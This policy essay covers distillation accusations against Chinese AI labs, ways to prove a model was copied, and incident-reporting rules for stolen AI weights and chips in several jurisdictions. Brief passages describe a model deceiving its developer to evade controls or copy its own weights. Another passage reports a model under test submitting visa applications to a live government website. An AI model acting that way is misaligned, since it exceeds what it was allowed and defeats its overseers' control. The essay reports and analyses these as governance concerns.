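None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June. China's Commerce Ministry has replied on their behalf. In July it said that American accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that American companies distilled Chinese models too, according to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims,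 vows countermeasures* that the ministry rejected the September advisory as groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on it.

To attribute the requests, Anthropic matched technical data from some of them with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's product plans. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. If these details are accurate, they are good evidence that people at the companies were querying Claude on a large scale. But Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust a company that competes with the accused and wants tighter export controls.

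The agencies' advisory lends support to the accusations, but it contains a mistake. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out at the beginning of that year. The error doesn't refute the rest of the advisory, but it is a reason to doubt that the lists were carefully checked.

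How much the accused companies gained is even less certain. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, while Reuters writes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Anthropic's figures count exchanges, which are a poor measure of benefit. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have been more valuable than MiniMax's 13 million if DeepSeek chose its questions better.

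Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of more than seven million pirated books. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that Washington can't call it fair use for American companies to train on the world's writing while calling it an attack for Chinese companies to train on American models' outputs. The comparison is fair on the question of permission, but it doesn't excuse fake accounts or affect whether the accusations are true.

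### Why derivation is harder to prove

A provider's records can show at most that someone collected the answers. To show that a particular model was trained on them, the provider needs evidence from that model, and most of the methods above fail. Weight fingerprints don't work because the student has its own weights, which the developer may have trained from scratch. Planted answers will normally be missing too, because they appear only in response to a secret prompt that the distiller doesn't know.

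Similar behaviour is weak evidence that one model was copied from another. Two models may favour the same phrases because one learned from the other, because both learned from a third, or because both were trained on a web now full of AI-generated text. A model's statements about its identity are no better evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes called itself Qwen when users asked in Chinese who it was, according to *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?*. That doesn't show that Anthropic trained it on Qwen's outputs, since the web contains many conversations in which Qwen gives its name. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese model that calls itself Claude.

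A provider could mark its model's answers, for example by slightly favouring certain words according to a secret rule. A student model trained on enough of these answers might favour the same words, and the provider could test for this with the same statistics as for a planted prompt. But the distiller may first rewrite the answers or mix them with other data, and a positive result would not show whether a company queried the provider or bought the text from somebody else.

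### What proof achieves

All these tests require a model that the owner suspects is a copy. If an intelligence service runs a stolen model on an isolated network, the owner cannot send it prompts and may never learn that the copy exists.

Proof of copying is more useful when the holder is a company that sells a service abroad. A court can award damages against its foreign assets, and cloud companies and customers may stop dealing with it to avoid trouble. The owner also learns that the weights have leaked, and a mark unique to each copy may help identify a leaker at home even when the owner cannot act against the new holder.

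Evidence that a model was copied is less useful when no law covers the copying or no authority is willing to act. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in Fortune that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. An American official told Reuters that when American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July 2026, their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. By late June, the Commerce Department had also held off putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, even though a government committee had judged the company a security risk.

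## Who must be told when weights or chips are stolen

AI developers and chip exporters have looser reporting duties than American hospitals that use radioactive material. A hospital that loses a strong radioactive source must telephone the authorities within hours, even if nobody has been hurt. California's and New York's laws on leading AI models require developers to report stolen weights only after the theft has led to a death or an injury.

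### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires "frontier developers", who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

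A developer that finds an intruder has copied its best model therefore does not have to report the theft under this provision unless someone is injured, even if the thief uses the copy to steal $300 million from banks. Financial damage can count separately as the result of a "catastrophic risk", but only above $1 billion.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. But this deadline also applies only to critical safety incidents. Read literally, that means a theft that endangers people doesn't trigger the 24-hour deadline until it has injured someone.

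The law's reporting rule is stricter for deception by a model than for theft by a person. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This applies even if no harm has occurred. A model that used deception to copy its own weights could meet this definition.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same condition of death or injury but a shorter deadline, 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reports go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has already opened an online portal,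 according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

New York originally had a much earlier trigger. A 2025 draft from the New York State Senate covered theft, accidental release and "escape" of weights if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. According to the National Law Review, the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 still worked this way. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that she had negotiated an amendment with lawmakers. The amended law copies California's definition of an incident almost word for word.

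The office could partly reverse this change without a new law, because the Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. It could try to require developers to report a theft even if it has not yet caused any injury, though a developer might object that lawmakers deliberately removed that duty.

Both states can fine only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, for failing to report. The maximum fine is $1 million in California, while in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under both laws, only the company that trained the model has to report a leak. A cloud company that stores the weights or a customer with an early copy does not, although the Mistral leak began with a customer.

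Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent safety audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission and national authorities "without undue delay", according to recital 115, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Foreign companies have the same duties if they offer such a model in the EU.

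The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so this definition alone may not cover a thief who copies a file and does nothing visible with it. The detailed reporting rules are in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of weights. Signatories must report such a breach within five days and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

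The five days begin when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company then updates its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. These updates let the company send a warning before it knows exactly what the intruder took.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with the Act but can propose their own way of doing so. It is also unclear how bad a breach must be to count as serious. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the reporting criteria among the questions the code leaves open. A company could argue that an intruder who reached the weights but probably didn't copy them caused no serious breach.

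### The withdrawn export control on weights

For four months in 2025, the United States had an export rule for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it in January as part of a wider rule on AI chips. It would have required a licence to send a model's unpublished weights abroad if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. An exception covered many transfers to companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries.

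Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

The licences would have given the government a record of some lawful copies abroad and who held them, which is a small part of what a registry would contain. The rule would have done little to reveal an intrusion, because stolen copies would not appear in licence applications. Its main effect on security would have been to let BIS refuse transfers to poorly protected data centres or set conditions on them.

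### Stolen and diverted chips

American export rules impose no general duty to report stolen or diverted chips. Exporters must keep records for five years, and once they know that a shipment broke the rules, they may not keep financing or servicing it. Telling BIS about the violation is normally voluntary. BIS offers lower penalties to companies that report themselves, and has treated a deliberate decision not to report as a reason for higher penalties.

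Some foreign data centres must also send BIS an inventory report twice a year as a condition of their approval. The proposed Chip Security Act could add a duty to report chips that fail a location check. None of these duties covers a truckload of chips stolen on the way between two American data centres, because the chips have not left the country. The owner will probably call the police and its insurer, but export law doesn't require it to.

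Smugglers have no reason to report the chips they divert, so lawmakers have proposed paying other people to report them. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward informants with 10% to 30% of the fine that BIS collects, if the fine exceeds $1 million. Foreigners could also receive rewards, and employers could not lawfully retaliate against informants, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

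Such rewards could expose schemes that an inspection would miss. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, a warehouse worker who moved labels to dummy servers would have known more than the inspector who later read them. Paying foreigners makes sense because much of the repacking happens abroad. But the reward is paid only if a fine is collected, so someone who exposes a shell company with no money may get nothing.

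The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A House committee had already approved its own version 43 to 1 (FastDemocracy, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The bill was still pending in the House in June (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026). It will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

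California's law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report problems, but it doesn't pay them for reporting. They may go to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Hiding a theft that has injured nobody wouldn't violate the reporting rule. But large developers must also follow their own published security plans, so an employee could report a company for breaking its promises about protecting weights.

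### The duties compared

| Item and rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Who else may be warned | What the authority can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong radioactive source, US | Theft or loss, even without harm | Immediately to 4 hours in most cases | Nuclear regulator, often police | Other agencies, and other states through the IAEA | Search, warn the public, penalise the holder |
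| Weights, California | Theft that results in death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or police or another authority for imminent danger | State and federal bodies | Review the report; the Attorney General can seek a fine for not reporting |
| Weights, New York (from 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Department of Financial Services, or police or another authority for imminent danger | Other government bodies | Same as California; the office can also add reporting rules |
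| Weights, EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration | 5 days | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to warn other developers | Request information, evaluate the model, demand safeguards |
| AI chips, US export rules | No general duty | None in general | BIS, if the company reports | Exporters, if BIS publishes a warning or blacklists a buyer | Investigate, fine, refuse licences |

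The deadline for reporting a missing radioactive source starts when someone discovers it is gone. California and New York require a report of stolen weights only after the theft leads to an injury, which may happen long after the thief has copied the weights.

### A theft in January

Suppose an intruder copies a model in January, and the developer finds traces of the theft in March. In October, a criminal uses the stolen model in an attack that injures several people.

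Under a rule like the one for strong radioactive sources, the developer would call the authorities in March. Under the EU code, it would have five days from discovering the theft to report it. In New York, it would have 72 hours after it had good reason to believe that the stolen model had contributed to the October injuries. In California, it would have 15 days after discovering that the model had contributed to them.

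In both states, the developer may never make that connection. The criminal runs the copy on private hardware, so the developer can't see the prompts or the answers. Police might find instructions written by an AI model, but they would still have to show which model wrote them and that this copy came from the January theft.

Requiring a report only after an injury is reasonable for a machine that may break down, since regulators don't want a report on every harmless fault. It is poorly suited to copied weights, because the thief can keep copying them before anyone is hurt. A report in March might still let the authorities find the first server, but by October the model could be on hundreds of servers.

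An earlier trigger for reporting would help only if the developer noticed the theft. If developers discovered only 20% of thefts, for example, the authorities would remain unaware of the other 80% even if developers reported every theft they found. Rules on reporting stolen weights therefore need to be accompanied by requirements to keep logs, review them and let outsiders test the security.

California and New York accept incident reports from the public, which could help when a researcher finds stolen weights on a website. Requiring cloud companies and customers with copies of the weights to report suspected leaks would probably help more, because they may be the only ones with the relevant logs.

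### Federal proposals

In October 2026, the federal government began asking developers to report incidents sooner. Anthropic had disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary security practices.

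A Senate bill, S. 5601, would make incident reporting a condition of large Pentagon contracts. It covers companies that have at least $100 million in AI contracts and either spend heavily on AI research or use a model from a company that does. When bidding, these companies would have to report known or suspected material incidents, including theft and exfiltration, and then update the information at least every 90 days. They would have to give notice of an acute national security risk within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

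This trigger suits weights much better because it requires only a suspicion of theft. But the longest interval, 90 days, is more than enough time to copy a file and pass it on, so the rule's effectiveness would depend heavily on whether companies treated a suspected theft as an acute risk. The rule also might not cover a developer without Pentagon contracts, even if its model were just as dangerous.

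The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. It applies to systems offered to third parties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so it would probably not cover the theft of an unreleased model. That would be a serious omission, because an unreleased model may be more capable than anything on sale.

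Congress also has to decide whether a federal rule should replace the state ones. None of the three leading bills on advanced AI would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would send incident reports to the Commerce Department and override some state reporting laws. Reporting to a single recipient would be simpler for a company responding to an intrusion. But if the federal rule also required reports only after an injury, they would still come late.

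### The case for a shared database

A regulator that receives a report can do little for other developers if it keeps the report to itself. Intruders often use the same method against several companies. Suppose they attack five developers, and each has an independent 20% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Each of the five companies has only a 20% chance of learning about the attack on its own, but if they shared a database, any company that discovered it could warn the other four.

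The database would also need to include near misses, such as when an intruder reaches the weights but fails to remove them. Confirmed thefts are so rare that a record of them alone might stay empty for years, even while the same security control was failing at several companies. NASA has collected near-miss reports from pilots in the United States since 1976. It removes the pilots' names before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days.

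Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the same factual record. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that state regulators share reports on a platform that financial regulators already use to exchange confidential information. New York is a convenient place to start because its AI office is part of the state's financial regulator, and the RAISE Act already lets the office pass reports to other government bodies. States would then no longer miss dangers that another state knew about, but other developers would still need a separate warning.

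Developers have begun to share some information about vulnerabilities and threats directly with each other, under a 2025 agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. A private group can move faster than a regulator, but its members can choose what to withhold, and companies outside the group may not be told anything. The federal government's 2025 AI plan proposed a separate centre, led by Homeland Security, for sharing information about AI security threats.

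### Liability, secrets and false alarms

Companies may fear that a report will be used against them in court. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this will hold in practice. California and New York exempt incident reports from public records laws. This prevents journalists from obtaining the reports through records requests but doesn't give developers immunity from lawsuits.

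As a possible compromise, regulators could follow the aviation model and waive penalties for near misses that companies report promptly, while keeping penalties for recklessness and concealment. If they also waived penalties for actual thefts, a careless company might find it cheaper to report thefts than to prevent them.

The database could also help thieves. Its reports on how intruders got past developers' defences would be valuable to any intelligence service, and competitors could use them to learn about each other's systems. The IAEA's database for radioactive sources handles a similar problem by letting states share the basic facts widely and withhold the details. An AI database could likewise share the method of entry and the intruder's internet addresses without naming the victim or describing its remaining defences. Anyone who knew the industry could still identify the company from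 some reports.

Requiring a report on suspicion alone makes false alarms harder to avoid. If ten companies each reported two unexplained reads of a weight file every week, the recipient would get 1,040 reports a year. If one were a real theft, more than 99.9% would be false alarms, and the staff might overlook the real one. New York's "reasonable belief" standard would reduce the number of reports if the state applied it to the theft itself. Developers could look for an innocent explanation first, but only for a day or two, since a deadline is of little use if the investigation can go on indefinitely.

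### How an authority could use a report about weights

Whoever receives a theft report can use it most quickly by warning other companies. Those companies can then search their own logs for the intruder's network addresses and programs, and check any supplier they share with the victim. The warning doesn't have to name the stolen model, so it can go out before the victim has finished investigating.

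The victim and its suppliers can also replace the passwords and access keys that the intruder used. This can stop the intruder from returning for the next model, though it can't make a readable copy useless. If the intruder took only encrypted weights, the developer can replace the encryption key and destroy the old one. A report within hours may matter a great deal in that case, because an intruder still inside the network may be looking for the old key.

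The authorities can prepare for misuse even if they can't find the thief. The developer still has the original model and usually knows from its own tests what the model does well. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use it to search widely used programs, so their makers can fix the flaws before the thief exploits them. If the tests suggest that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, health agencies and companies that sell synthetic DNA can watch for unusual orders. These measures cost money, and to choose among them, officials need to know which model was stolen.

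Tracing where a thief runs the model is harder. A model the size of Kimi K3 could run on 16 B200 chips, or about two servers, far below the 334 chips at which the remote-access rule of November 2026 begins to apply. Cloud companies could still search for an unaltered file by its hash, or check whether a suspicious customer uses the intruder's addresses and payment details. If they found the file, they could preserve the server's logs for the police before closing the account. If a state ran the model in its own data centre, the authorities would have to rely on intelligence work to find it.
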